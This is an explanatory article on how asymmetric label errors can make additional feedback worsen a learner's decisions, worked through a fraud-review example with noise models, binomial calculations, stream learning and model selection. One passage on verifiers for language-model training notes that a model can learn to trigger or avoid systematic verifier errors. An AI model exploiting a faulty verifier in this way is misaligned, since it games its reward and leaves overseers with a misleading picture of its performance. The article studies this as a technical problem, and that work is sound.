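# How asymmetric label errors can make more feedback harm a learner

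## What are asymmetric label errors, and when does feedback count as harmful?

In supervised learning, a program called the learner uses labeled examples, such as payments marked fraudulent or honest, to learn how to decide new cases. Some of the labels are usually wrong. Label errors are asymmetric when the source of the labels gets one class wrong more often than the other. For example, a reviewer might miss many frauds but rarely mark an honest payment as fraudulent. With such errors, a learner can make worse decisions as it receives more labels, even if the cases to be labeled are chosen at random.

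Suppose a payments company handles many transactions that look identical to it, and 70% of them are fraudulent. A learner has to block or allow each one, and blocking an honest payment is as bad as allowing a fraudulent one. Blocking everything is wrong 30% of the time, and allowing everything is wrong 70% of the time. No rule can have an error rate below 30%, because nothing visible separates the honest payments from the fraudulent ones. The learner doesn't know that 70% are fraudulent and relies on a reviewer, who investigates some of the transactions and reports on each. The reviewer misses 40% of the frauds but never reports an honest payment as fraudulent. The example is invented, so any results from it are calculations, not experimental findings.

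### True labels, recorded labels and the two error rates

The true label of a transaction is what it actually was, and the recorded label is what the reviewer reported. By convention the thing the reviewer looks for, here fraud, is the positive class. Two probabilities describe the reviewer's errors:

- the false-negative rate, β, is the probability that the reviewer records a true positive as negative (a fraud as legitimate);
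- the false-positive rate, α, is the probability that the reviewer records a true negative as positive (an honest payment as fraud).

In the example, β = 0.4 and α = 0. Out of 100 transactions, 70 are fraudulent, and the reviewer labels 42 of these as fraud and 28 as legitimate. The reviewer labels all 30 legitimate transactions correctly, so 72 of the 100 labels are correct.

The informativeness of the labels, J = 1 − α − β, combines the two rates. Statisticians know it as Youden's index. Since 1 − β is the share of frauds that the reviewer catches, J is also the gap between how often frauds and how often honest payments end up on record as fraud: 60% minus 0%, or 0.6. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of automatic answer-checking, express the same thing as an equation. With 1 for positive and 0 for negative,

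average recorded label = α + J × (true label).

J is the probability that a fraud is recorded as fraud minus the probability that an honest payment is recorded as fraud. When J = 1, every label is correct. When J = 0, the labels are unrelated to whether a payment is fraudulent, and when J is negative, the learner would do better to reverse them.

J measures how informative the labels are, but it does not determine the direction of the errors. The first three reviewers below all have a J of 0.6.

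| Reviewer | α | β | J | Wrong labels per 100 transactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses 40% of frauds, invents none | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 28 |
| Gets 20% of each class wrong | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 20 |
| Catches every fraud, accuses 40% of honest payers | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 12 |
| Reports 30% of all transactions at random | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 58 |

The last column depends on how common fraud is as well as on the reviewer. If only 30% of the transactions were fraudulent, the first and third reviewers would swap their figures of 28 and 12. The accuracy of a source of labels is therefore little use on its own, and we need to know both rates.

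Error rates as lopsided as the example's occur in practice. Gupta and Joshi's survey covers verifiers, which are programs or models that mark a language model's answers right or wrong to provide a training reward. On a standard set of mathematics problems, one rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones. The error rates of a learned scoring model, AceMath-7B-RM, were even closer to the fraud reviewer's. It rejected 39.2% of correct responses and accepted only 2.0% of incorrect ones, which gives J = 0.588. The incorrect responses in that test were artificially corrupted, so the 2.0% may not hold for mistakes that a model makes by itself.

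### Kinds of label error

Over time, researchers have let the chance of a label error depend on more factors in their models. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes the main models and their origins.

The simplest is symmetric error, where every label has the same chance η of being wrong, whatever the case and whatever the truth. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed it in 1988 as "random classification noise", with η below one half. Take a decision rule whose true error rate is R. It disagrees with a recorded label in two situations: the label is right and the rule wrong, or the label is wrong and the rule right. The total is

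(1 − η)R + η(1 − R) = η + (1 − 2η)R,

which grows with R. On average, then, the rule with fewer true errors also disagrees less with the faulty labels. If the reviewer got 20% of each class wrong, always blocking would disagree with 38% of the labels and always allowing with 62%, so the better rule would still look better.

Asymmetric errors, also called class-conditional errors, have separate rates α and β. Diochnos traces the two-rate model to Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell's 1998 analysis of co-training, a method in which two learners use different features of the same examples and supply each other with labels. The usual condition is α + β < 1, or J > 0. One rate can still exceed a half. For example, a reviewer who missed 60% of frauds but raised no false alarms would have a J of 0.4.

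The same errors give different rates when measured from the recorded classes. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016) uses the share of each recorded class that really belongs to the other. In the fraud example, every recorded fraud is genuine, but 28 of the 58 transactions recorded as legitimate, or 48%, are frauds. Blanchard and colleagues require the two shares to sum to less than one, which is equivalent to J > 0. They say this means that "in a certain sense" "a majority of the labels are correct on average". The qualifier is needed because the condition can hold even when most labels are wrong. If 90% of the transactions were fraudulent and the reviewer missed 60% of the frauds, the condition would hold and 54 labels in 100 would be wrong.

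Their paper also separates label errors from mistakes caused by overlap between classes that look alike. In the example, overlap accounts for the 30% of decisions that even the best rule gets wrong, and the reviewer's misses add label errors to that. Much of the earlier theory, including Angluin and Laird's, assumed that classes don't overlap.

Label errors are most asymmetric when they run in only one direction, with α or β near zero. When α is zero, the learner in effect has a set of examples known to be positive and a remainder that mixes both classes. Blanchard and colleagues point out that this is the problem of learning from positive and unlabelled examples, which has its own literature.

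Symmetric and class-conditional errors are both uniform, meaning that their rates depend on at most the true label. The rates of case-dependent errors also vary with the case. A reviewer might miss 10% of crude frauds and 70% of elaborate ones. If the two are equally common, β is still 0.4 overall, even though the reviewer misses most of the elaborate frauds. The model of Pascal Massart and Élodie Nédélec (2006) allows the error rate to differ from case to case as long as it stays under a fixed bound below one half, which excludes the 70% rate in this example. Tsybakov noise, which dates to work by Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov in 1999, allows rates arbitrarily close to one half but limits how many cases can have them. Scott Decatur's 1997 model divides the cases into a fixed number of groups, by their features, their true label or both, and gives each group its own rate.

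For a learner that takes actions or writes answers, the action or answer is part of the case. Gupta and Joshi call an error systematic if it depends on a property of the response, such as its format or a keyword, because a model in training can learn to trigger or avoid such an error but not a random one. The fraud reviewer's errors are uniform because the reviewer has the same 40% chance of missing each fraud of this kind.

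Researchers use different names for these categories. In a widely cited 2014 survey, Benoît Frénay and Michel Verleysen classify errors that depend on the features of a case as "noisy not at random", while Diochnos reserves that phrase for errors that an adversary may choose.

### Random labelling, streams and bandits

The reviewer's error rates are separate from how cases are chosen for review. Under random labelling, every example has the same probability of being labelled, whatever its content or true label. If the company sends one transaction in ten for review, chosen at random, the labelling rate, q, is 0.1. About 70% of the reviewed transactions are then fraudulent, as in the whole stream. If the company reviewed only payments that customers complained about, the reviewer would see too much fraud, and the learner would get a distorted picture even if every label were correct. Random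 selection prevents that distortion but doesn't change β, so the reviewer still misses 40% of the frauds in the sample.

A stream learner decides cases one at a time as they arrive and receives labels for some share q of them. With random labelling, its decisions don't affect which cases are labelled.

A bandit repeatedly chooses one of several actions and sees feedback only on that action, so its choices determine what it can learn about. The standard measure of its performance is regret, the true reward it loses by not always taking the best action.

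### What counts as harm

Feedback is harmful when the expected true quality of a learner's decisions falls as the number of labels rises, with everything else held fixed, including the learning algorithm, the mix of cases, how cases are chosen for labelling, and the reviewer's α and β. The definition uses expected quality because any single batch of labels can mislead by chance. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) likewise plots the error rate against the number of training examples, averaged over many independent draws of the training set.

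Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, give the formal opposite of harm. Write R(n) for the true error rate of a learner trained on n examples. The learner is monotone at n if

E[R(n + 1) − R(n)] ≤ 0,

so that one more example does not, on average, make it worse. Harm is a failure of this inequality when the training labels are the recorded ones and R still counts errors against the true ones. A slow decline can be hard to detect one example at a time, and Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, therefore measure the largest rise in error between any two training-set sizes, however far apart.

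With correct labels, more feedback does no harm in the fraud example. The learner blocks if most of its labels are fraud, allows if most are legitimate, and tosses a coin if there is a tie. Allowing is wrong 40 percentage points more often than blocking, so the expected error is 0.3 + 0.4 × (probability that the learner allows). This is 50% with no labels, 42% with one correct label, 38.6% with three and 33.1% with eleven, and it approaches 30% as more are added. Loog and colleagues note that learners which take a majority vote among identical cases are monotone in this sense for every distribution of cases. If such a learner gets worse with more labels from the reviewer, the cause is therefore errors in those labels.

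Other learners can get worse with more data for reasons unrelated to wrong labels. On ordinary benchmark data, Yan and colleagues found that about 14% of learning curves were significantly ill-behaved, meaning that they rose somewhere or bent the wrong way. The share ranged from 1.5% for decision trees to 58.1% for the sigmoid support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by a boundary. It was 60% for a dummy baseline that always predicts the most common class. Loog and Viering distinguish peaking, where the error rises for a while and then falls again, from dipping, where performance passes its best point and never returns to it, even with unlimited data. Dipping is much more serious for anyone deciding whether to buy more labels, because buying more doesn't fix it.

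Feedback is harmful if it makes the decisions worse, even when the labels are free. Feedback that costs more than it is worth isn't necessarily harmful. A thousand more reviews, for example, may improve the decisions, but by less than enough to justify the reviewers' wages.

Label errors can also merely delay a learner, so that it needs more labels to reach a given quality but still improves as it gets them. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) examines whether errors only slow learning or reverse its outcome when language models are trained against faulty verifiers. In its model, this depends on the sign of J, and when J is above zero, errors mainly change the speed of learning. The fraud reviewer's J of 0.6 is well above zero. But the result concerns a particular kind of training. A learner that has to choose outright between blocking and allowing can fail even when J is positive,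 because one-directional errors shift the point at which it switches from one to the other.

Finally, harm is measured against the true labels, not the recorded ones. Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016) stress in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness* that the purpose of learning from noisy labels is still to make few errors against the truth. Diochnos accordingly distinguishes a rule's risk, which is its error rate against true labels, from its disagreement rate, which is how often it differs from labels that may be faulty. The rule that blocks every transaction has a risk of 30%, because 30 in every 100 payments are honest. Its disagreement rate with the reviewer is 58%, because the reviewer also missed 28 frauds. A company that scores its learner against the reviewer's reports sees only the 58%. To measure the 30%, it needs clean labels, which are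 labels it knows to be correct. Getting them usually takes an audit that is more thorough and more expensive than the ordinary review.

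## Why do errors in one direction change decisions instead of only slowing learning?

A learner can estimate how often a kind of transaction is fraudulent only from how often the reviewer reports fraud, and a reviewer who misses frauds makes that reported rate too low. If the true rate is above the threshold where the learner switches from allowing to blocking, and the reported rate is below it, the learner will end up allowing transactions that it should block, however many labels it collects.

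### How the errors move the cut

Write η for the probability that a case of a given kind is truly positive (and not for an error rate, as in Angluin and Laird's model). A case can go on record as positive in two ways. Either it is positive and the reviewer catches it, which has probability η(1 − β), or it is negative and the reviewer gets it wrong, which has probability (1 − η)α. Adding the two gives

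recorded frequency = η(1 − β) + (1 − η)α = α + Jη.

*Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) gives the same derivation. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) uses a more general version in which both error rates can vary from case to case. In the fraud example, α is 0, J is 0.6 and η is 0.7, so the reviewer reports fraud 42% of the time.

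If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best rule is to block when η is above 1/2. A learner that takes its labels at face value blocks when the recorded frequency is above 1/2. By the formula, this happens when

η > (1/2 − α) / J.

The learner sets its threshold at one half, but the label errors shift the effective threshold on η to the value on the right. For the fraud reviewer, that value is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Suppose the company handles four kinds of payment, with fraud rates of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The reviewer reports fraud in 36%, 42%, 48% and 54% of them, so the learner blocks only the last kind. It wrongly allows the other three, as it would any kind with η between 0.5 and 0.83, even though the labels are much better than chance.

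False alarms instead lower the fraud rate above which the learner blocks a type of payment. With the reviewer who catches every fraud but accuses 40% of honest payers, that threshold falls to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, so the learner would block some types of payment that are honest four times out of five.

When α and β are equal, the right-hand side is (1/2 − α)/(1 − 2α), which is 1/2 again. A reviewer who gets 20% of each class wrong has the same J of 0.6, but these errors move the recorded frequencies towards 1/2 without moving any across it. A kind that is 70% fraudulent has a recorded frequency of 62%, and one that is 30% fraudulent has a recorded frequency of 38%.

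This protection depends on the cut being in the middle, so even symmetric errors can change decisions when the costs are unequal. If letting a fraud through cost four times as much as blocking an honest payment, the best rule would be to block when η was above 0.2. A learner that applied that cut to this second reviewer's labels would actually be cutting η at (0.2 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0, and it would block every kind of payment that included any fraud.

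As long as J is positive, the errors preserve the order of the cases, so a kind with more fraud also has more recorded fraud. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which applies this theory to a problem in astronomy, concludes that a learner can get an optimal scoring of cases directly from the noisy labels, and that the only difficulty is finding the threshold. A learner that knew α and β could therefore move its threshold back. The sign of J was enough in Rad and colleagues' model of language-model training because it determines whether the order is preserved, but it is not enough here because decisions depend on the threshold.

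### Why more labels then make it worse

In the earlier example, a single kind of transaction is fraudulent 70% of the time, and the learner follows the majority of its labels. Each label favours blocking, the right decision, with probability p, which is 0.7 if the labels are correct and 0.42 if they come from the reviewer. The table gives the probability that the majority favours blocking, calculated from the binomial distribution.

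| Number of labels | Correct labels (p = 0.7) | 20% of each class wrong (p = 0.62) | 40% of frauds missed (p = 0.42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 101 | above 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

The learner's expected error is 50% with no labels. It rises to 53.2% with one label from the fraud reviewer, 55.9% with five and about 68% with 101, and it approaches 70%, the error rate of allowing everything. A learner that started with a sound belief that such payments are mostly fraudulent would have a lower initial error, so its error could rise by more.

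The decline is not an accident of the numbers in the table. Suppose the learner has 2k − 1 labels and receives two more. These can change its decision only if the vote was one apart and both new labels go against the majority. Working through the cases, the probability of a right decision changes by

(2p − 1) × C(2k − 1, k) × [p(1 − p)]^k,

where C(2k − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k labels out of 2k − 1. Everything after the first bracket is positive, so the sign depends only on whether p is above one half. If it is, each extra pair of labels helps, and if it isn't, each extra pair does damage. (An even number of labels gives the same result as the odd number before it, because of the coin toss for ties.)

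This is Condorcet's jury theorem in reverse. Condorcet argued in 1785 that if jurors decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict, and that this probability approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is more likely to be wrong, a larger jury is less likely to reach the right verdict.

The theorem works against the learner here even though 72% of the reviewer's labels are correct. Each label describes one transaction, but the learner counts it as a vote on how to treat the whole group. In every 100 labels, the 30 correct reports of honest payments and the 28 missed frauds all count as votes for allowing. Those 58 votes outnumber the 42 from reported frauds.

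The expected share of recorded frauds is 0.42 for any number of labels, which is 0.28 below the true share. Statisticians call this gap bias. More labels reduce only the variance around 0.42, with the standard deviation falling from 0.22 with five labels to 0.05 with 101. Because the learner makes the right decision only when chance lifts the recorded share above one half, reducing the variance makes right decisions rarer. They happen quite often with five labels and hardly ever with 101.

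In the middle column, errors only slow learning. That reviewer's labels have the same J, but the learner still approaches certainty and just needs more labels, whereas no number of labels is enough for the learner in the last column. Diochnos gives a theorem of Angluin and Laird that quantifies the delay for symmetric errors. It applies to a learner that has a finite list of rules, one of which is perfect, and picks the rule that disagrees least with its labels. If the error rate is at most e, the number of labels that suffices for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)². An error rate of 20% multiplies this bound by 2.8, and one of 40% multiplies it by 25.

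### How many errors it takes

When the reviewer only misses positives, the recorded frequency is (1 − β)η. For a kind that is mostly positive, this falls below one half, and more labels do harm, when

β > 1 − 1/(2η).

At η = 0.7 the limit is 0.29, so the learner would still make the right decision if a reviewer missed a quarter of the frauds. The limit is 0.17 at η = 0.6, 0.44 at η = 0.9 and 0.5 at η = 1. The closer η is to 0.5, the fewer errors it takes to reverse the decision.

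Cannings and colleagues prove the general condition for two error rates. Rearranged for a kind with η above one half, it states that the best decision on recorded labels is also the best on true labels if

J(2η − 1) > β − α.

The term 2η − 1 is the proportion of positives minus the proportion of negatives. In the fraud example, the left side is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the right side is 0.4, so the condition fails. At η = 0.9, the left side is 0.48, so the condition narrowly holds. If the condition holds by some margin for every kind of case, nearest-neighbour classifiers (which decide by majority vote among similar cases) and support vector machines approach the best possible error rate as labels accumulate.

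Even just inside the limit, learning can take many more labels. At η = 0.9 the reviewer reports fraud 54% of the time, so the margin between fraud and honest payments shrinks from 80 percentage points to 8. A majority vote over five correct labels is right 99% of the time, while a vote over 101 of the reviewer's labels is right only 79% of the time. A company that stopped at 101 labels might think they were useless, when it needed several hundred more.

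When most payments of a kind are honest, missed frauds don't harm the decision, and they speed up learning. If 30% of such payments are fraudulent, the reviewer reports 18% as fraud, so a single label favours the right decision, which is to allow the payment, 82% of the time instead of 70%. Cannings and colleagues also found cases in which wrong labels improve a nearest-neighbour classifier, and they believe theirs is the first formal result of this sort. Whether a reviewer does more harm than good therefore depends on how many kinds of payment have η between the true cut and the shifted one.

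If the true labels are close to certain, there are no such kinds, and a learner that judges each kind separately is safe unless the reviewer misses more than half of the positives. Several published guarantees rely on near-certainty. For its results on errors whose rate varies, *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) requires that some rule make no mistakes on clean labels. In *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) assume that each example is more likely to receive its true label than any other. They consider this reasonable because reported error rates in real data sets range from 8.0% to 38.5%.

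The fraud reviewer meets that assumption, since each fraud has a 60% chance of being recorded as fraud. The harm still arises because honest and fraudulent payments can look the same. Zhou and colleagues' guarantee also requires that the classes be separable, meaning that the visible features determine the true label, and that the network be flexible enough to fit it. Without separable classes, neither an error rate below one half nor a majority of correct labels is enough to prevent the harm.

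The limit of one half applies to each kind of case, not to the average. Suppose the reviewer misses 40% of frauds on average but 70% of the elaborate ones. A learner that could distinguish the elaborate kind of payment from the rest would still learn to allow all payments of that kind, even if every one was a fraud.

### Simple rules can fail much sooner

The conditions so far assume that the learner can decide separately for each kind of case, but many learners can't because they choose from a limited set of rules. Suppose that 60% of payments are blatant frauds, the other 40% are obviously honest, and the learner has to treat them all alike. Blocking everything is then better than allowing everything, with an error rate of 40% against 60%. A learner that could separate the two groups would still decide correctly with the fraud reviewer, because it would see fraud reported in 60% of the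 frauds and none of the honest payments. The restricted learner sees fraud reported in only 36% of all payments, so it allows everything. Putting unlike cases together creates an overlap even when the label of each case is nearly certain.

A learner can also fail on faulty labels when its rules are flexible enough to get every case right. The best-known example is a theorem Philip Long and Rocco Servedio published in 2010. It concerns linear rules, which multiply each feature of a case by a weight, add up the results and predict "positive" if the score is above zero. To find the weights, a learner usually minimises a loss, a penalty for scores that disagree with the labels. Most popular losses are convex, meaning that as a score moves further to the wrong side, the penalty rises at least as steeply as before. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) restates the theorem. For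 any such loss (with some mild technical conditions) and any symmetric error rate between zero and one half, there is a simple problem that a linear rule could solve perfectly but on which minimising the loss gives a rule no better than a coin toss.

*What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) describes the data behind the theorem. There are four examples with two features each: one at (1, 0), two at (γ, −γ) and one at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small positive number. All four are truly positive, and the weights (1, 0) classify them all correctly. The learner sees many copies of these examples, a fixed share of which have the wrong label. The theorem is about symmetric errors, but the data contain no true negatives, so every wrong label is a positive labelled negative, and the theorem is in effect also about one-directional errors.

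A calculation with γ = 0.02, 10% of labels wrong and the common logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−score × label)), where the label is +1 or −1, shows how the rule fails. The example at (1, 0) has a score equal to the first weight. A large first weight would give the wrongly labelled copies of this example a large loss, so the total loss is lowest when the weight is about 2.5. The other three examples then have scores close to zero, and the learner can reduce its loss by raising them. Increasing the second weight raises the score of the example at (γ, 5γ) five times as fast as it lowers the score of each of the two examples at (γ, −γ). The loss is lowest when the second weight is about 9.3, which gives those two examples scores of 0.02 × (2.5 − 9.3), or about −0.14. The rule therefore gets both of them wrong, and its error rate on the true labels is 50%.

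Here β is only 0.1, far below the limit of 0.5 that applies when true labels are certain. More labels only bring the learner closer to these weights. Experiments on a larger version of the problem, in *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009), show the same mechanism. LogitBoost, which combines simple rules to reduce the logistic loss, ended with relatively large weights on mislabelled examples of the easy kinds and a small weight on each example of the hardest kind.

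Mansour and colleagues show that, on this problem, a loss that treats the two classes differently does not compensate for asymmetric errors. They extend the theorem to asymmetric losses and find that accuracy is still at most 50%. It can fall below 50% with enough errors and a sufficiently lopsided loss, which was impossible with the symmetric losses they considered.

They also argue that the failure comes from combining a convex loss with a linear rule, although the theorem is usually read as showing that convex losses are at fault. When their own boosting method builds decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers on the same data, using the same losses, it finds the best decisions at every error rate below one half. A tree can give each of the three points its own decision, so the limit from the previous section applies to it again.

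Replacing the loss may not help. The "unhinged" loss, 1 − (score × label), is robust to symmetric errors, meaning that a linear rule of bounded size that minimises it does no worse with them than without. But Long and Servedio construct clean, perfectly separable data on which such a rule meets this definition only because it is wrong half the time with or without label errors. They acknowledge that other researchers have obtained reasonable accuracy with this loss on natural data.

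Even symmetric errors can cause a lasting loss when the model is restricted. One example is linear discriminant analysis, another method that draws a straight boundary. It fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class and derives the boundary from the fits. Cannings and colleagues simulated a problem in which one class made up 90% of the cases, and they flipped 30% of the labels at random. The best possible error rate was 7.0%. With more data, the nearest-neighbour and support vector classifiers performed fairly well, but the error rate of linear discriminant analysis stayed above the best possible rate. According to their theory, such a gap is typical unless the two classes are equally common.

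The direction of errors also matters on real tasks, though real data are rarely as unfavourable as these constructed problems. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports tests on sorting texts into twelve topics, with the same share of labels corrupted in two ways. Each topic's wrong labels were either spread evenly over the other topics or all assigned to a single topic that was easily confused with it. With 20% of labels wrong, a simple classifier based on word frequencies lost 6.9 percentage points of accuracy when the errors were spread evenly and 10.1 when they were concentrated. With 40% wrong, it lost 19.5 and 35.1 points. A fine-tuned language encoder lost less at 20%, but it also did worse with concentrated errors, losing 7.4 points compared with 3.4 for evenly spread ones.

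The share of labels that each topic receives suggests why. When 40% of the labels are wrong, the true topic still gets 60% in both cases, but its nearest rival gets less than 4% if the errors are spread over eleven topics and 40% if they all go to one. With enough labels and no ambiguous texts, a learner that judged each text separately should still choose the true topic either way. The loss of 35 points shows how far a practical classifier with 2,818 training examples can be from that ideal. Each of the encoder's figures comes from a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

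### Choosing between models on faulty labels

Developers usually train several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best on held-out examples. If those examples also have faulty labels, developers can keep the wrong version. In the fraud example, allowing everything would conflict with 42% of the reviewer's labels and blocking everything would conflict with 58%, so the company would keep the rule that allows everything, even though it is the worse one.

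Toner and Storkey (2024) prove in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* that the model with the best score on noisy labels is guaranteed to be the best on clean labels only if the errors are symmetric, uniform across cases and not so common that they change which label is most likely. The guarantee here means that the result holds for every data distribution and every set of candidate models.

The two-class case shows why the errors must be symmetric. Suppose a kind of payment is fraudulent exactly half the time, so blocking and allowing it are equally good. They must also look equally good on the recorded labels, which means α + J/2 = 1/2. This holds only if α = β. If the rates differ, one decision looks better than the other at η = 1/2, and it still looks better at values of η slightly to one side, where it is actually worse.

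Toner and Storkey trained decision trees of increasing depth on data with 42% pairwise errors, where all mislabeled examples of a class get the same wrong label. The depth that scored highest on noisy held-out labels was 18% less accurate on clean labels than the best depth. Their worst-case bounds allow a larger gap. With 40% pairwise errors and a best accuracy of 50% on noisy labels, the chosen model could be up to 33 percentage points worse than the best one available.

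But the theorem only rules out a guarantee that holds for all data and all sets of models, so particular cases can still turn out well. Toner and Storkey show that if the errors leave the most likely label unchanged for every kind of case, and the set of models includes a rule that is the best possible for the true labels, that rule will also have the best expected score on the noisy labels. The decision trees evidently did not meet both conditions.

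Neural networks did much better than Toner and Storkey expected from their theory. They tested early stopping, in which training ends when held-out accuracy stops improving, on ten noisy versions of standard image data sets with six losses. In 93% of the settings, stopping by noisy labels gave final clean accuracy at least as high as stopping by clean labels, within the uncertainty of three runs. This included asymmetric errors. On the same data where decision trees had failed, a network's noisy and clean accuracy peaked at almost the same time. Toner and Storkey cannot fully explain these results and call their theory incomplete.

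Two features of these experiments limit what they imply for the fraud example. First, both versions of early stopping trained the network on faulty labels, so the 93% concerns when to stop, not how much the wrong labels had already reduced accuracy. Second, a picture of a handwritten digit nearly always has one right answer, so the most likely label stays the same until errors are very frequent. In the test with asymmetric errors on handwritten digits, the two ways of stopping gave the same results until the error rate reached 33%, when the most likely recorded label was no longer the true one, and diverged immediately afterward. For a kind of payment that is 70% fraudulent, the most likely recorded label changes at a miss rate of 29%, and the fraud reviewer already misses more than that.

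## Does labelling random examples from a stream protect the learner?

Labelling random examples protects the learner from an unrepresentative sample but not from label errors, because the reviewer still misses 40% of the frauds in the sample. In a stream, the learner keeps making decisions as labels arrive, so a higher labelling rate makes it reach the wrong decision sooner.

### A stream of 1,000 transactions

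Suppose 1,000 transactions of the 70% kind arrive one at a time. The learner blocks or allows each one on arrival and then, with probability q, gets the reviewer's label for it. Unlike the learner in the earlier calculations, this one starts with a sound belief, a Beta(4,2) prior, which is equivalent to having already seen four frauds and two legitimate payments. Its initial best guess at the fraud rate is 4/6, or 67%. Each payment labelled as fraud adds one to the fraud count, and each payment labelled as legitimate adds one to the legitimate count. The learner blocks when the fraud count is larger, allows when the legitimate count is larger, and tosses a coin if they are equal.

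After n labels, the two counts are on average 4 + 0.42n and 2 + 0.58n. They meet when 0.16n = 2, which is at n = 12.5. At q = 0.02, that many labels take 625 rounds to arrive. The learner is right 70% of the time before the switch and 30% afterwards, so its mean accuracy over the stream is

0.3 + 0.4 × 12.5 / (1,000q),

as long as the switch comes before the stream ends.

| Labelling rate q | Expected number of labels | Round of the switch, average path | Mean accuracy, average path | Mean accuracy, chance included | Mean accuracy with correct labels, chance included |
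|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 20 | 625 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 125 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 25 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.70 |

The average path is an approximation that assumes labels arrive at an exactly even pace and exactly 42% of them report fraud. The two columns on the right average over all possible sequences of labels. About half the learners have switched after 12 or 13 labels, as on the average path, but a learner that gets several fraud reports early can keep blocking for much longer. After 20 labels 39% still block, and after 100 about 8% do. Chance therefore softens the decline, most visibly at q = 0.1, but the order of the rows stays the same. Compared with a company that bought no labels, this one makes about 160 more wrong decisions at q = 0.02, 290 more at q = 0.1 and 375 more at q = 0.5.

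Even correct labels slightly lower the learner's accuracy at first, because its initial decision is already the best one and early evidence can only mislead it. Accuracy dips to 68% after four correct labels and then climbs back towards 70%, but it does not recover with the reviewer's labels.

The labelling rate affects when the learner switches, but not whether it eventually does. Below q = 0.0125, the average path has no switch within 1,000 transactions. In a stream of 10,000, a learner with q = 0.02 would still switch around round 625, and its mean accuracy on the average path would be 0.33 instead of 0.55. A firmer starting belief also only delays the switch. A Beta(40,20) prior gives the same best guess, but the first count's lead is ten times as large, so it takes 125 labels to erase it.

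### When the labels also correct something

A learner rarely starts out right about everything. Suppose the stream also contains a second kind of payment, only 10% of which are fraudulent. The learner keeps separate counts for each kind but starts both at four fraudulent and two legitimate, so at first it wrongly blocks the second kind. The reviewer reports fraud in just 6% of these payments. The counts cross after 2/0.88, or about 2.3 labels, so the learner stops blocking these payments and its accuracy on them rises from 10% to 90%.

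With enough labels, then, accuracy rises by 80 percentage points on the second kind and falls by 40 on the first. If the 70% kind makes up a share s of the stream, the overall change is

0.8(1 − s) − 0.4s = 0.8 − 1.2s,

which is negative only when s is above two thirds. Below that share, the learner ends up better off with the reviewer's labels than with none.

The learner can still receive too many labels. In a stream split equally between the two kinds of transaction, it is right 40% of the time without labels. Allowing for chance, its mean accuracy over 1,000 transactions is 63% at a labelling rate of q = 0.02 and about 66% at rates between 0.05 and 0.1. At q = 0.5, accuracy falls back to 62%, close to the 60% that the learner approaches with unlimited labels. The first few labels of each kind correct its decisions on the 10% kind, and further labels mostly worsen its decisions on the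 other. A company that saw accuracy rise by more than 20 points with a small labelling budget would have no obvious reason to expect a larger one to do worse.

### What random selection guarantees

Randomly chosen cases resemble the rest of the stream, whatever the learner has been deciding, so the company can use them to estimate how many fraud reports a full review would produce. If it sends a tenth of 1,000 transactions for review, it can expect 42 fraud reports. Dividing by q gives 420, the average number from a review of all 1,000. But the stream contains about 700 frauds, so even a full review would miss about 280 of them.

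Social scientists face the same problem when they label a large collection of texts with a classifier and use a random sample of human labels to correct it. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, describe the standard correction. If a text enters the sample with known probability π, its corrected value is

prediction + (human label − prediction) / π

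when it is in the sample, and just the prediction when it is not. Averaged over the random choice of sample, the prediction cancels out and only the human label remains. The method therefore works however poor the classifier is, as long as the people in the sample label correctly. If they don't, the corrected value "inherits the human bias", and knowing π exactly does not help. To remove that bias too, Chew and Williams need a second random sample, drawn from the first, in which an expert supplies labels that they can treat as correct.

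### Harm from selection when every label is right

The way cases are chosen can also harm a learner whose labels are all correct. In the standard example, apple tasting, a learner has to taste or discard each apple in a series, and finds out whether an apple was rotten only if it tastes it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) credits Helmbold and colleagues with the first study of the problem, in 2000, and gives two practical versions. People seldom check the messages that a spam filter removes, so the filter gets feedback only on the ones it lets through. If a court keeps a prisoner in custody because a program predicts a new offence, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right.

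How much this missing feedback hurts the learner depends on which decision leaves the label unseen. Suppose the apples are numbered, and exactly one number is good. A learner that saw every label could discard apples until the good one appeared, and would make only one mistake. An apple taster that discards everything never learns which number is good, while one that tastes everything keeps eating rotten apples. Even the best apple taster must expect a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to √T over T rounds. If exactly one number is rotten instead, the learner can taste everything until it eats a rotten apple, then avoid that number, making only one mistake.

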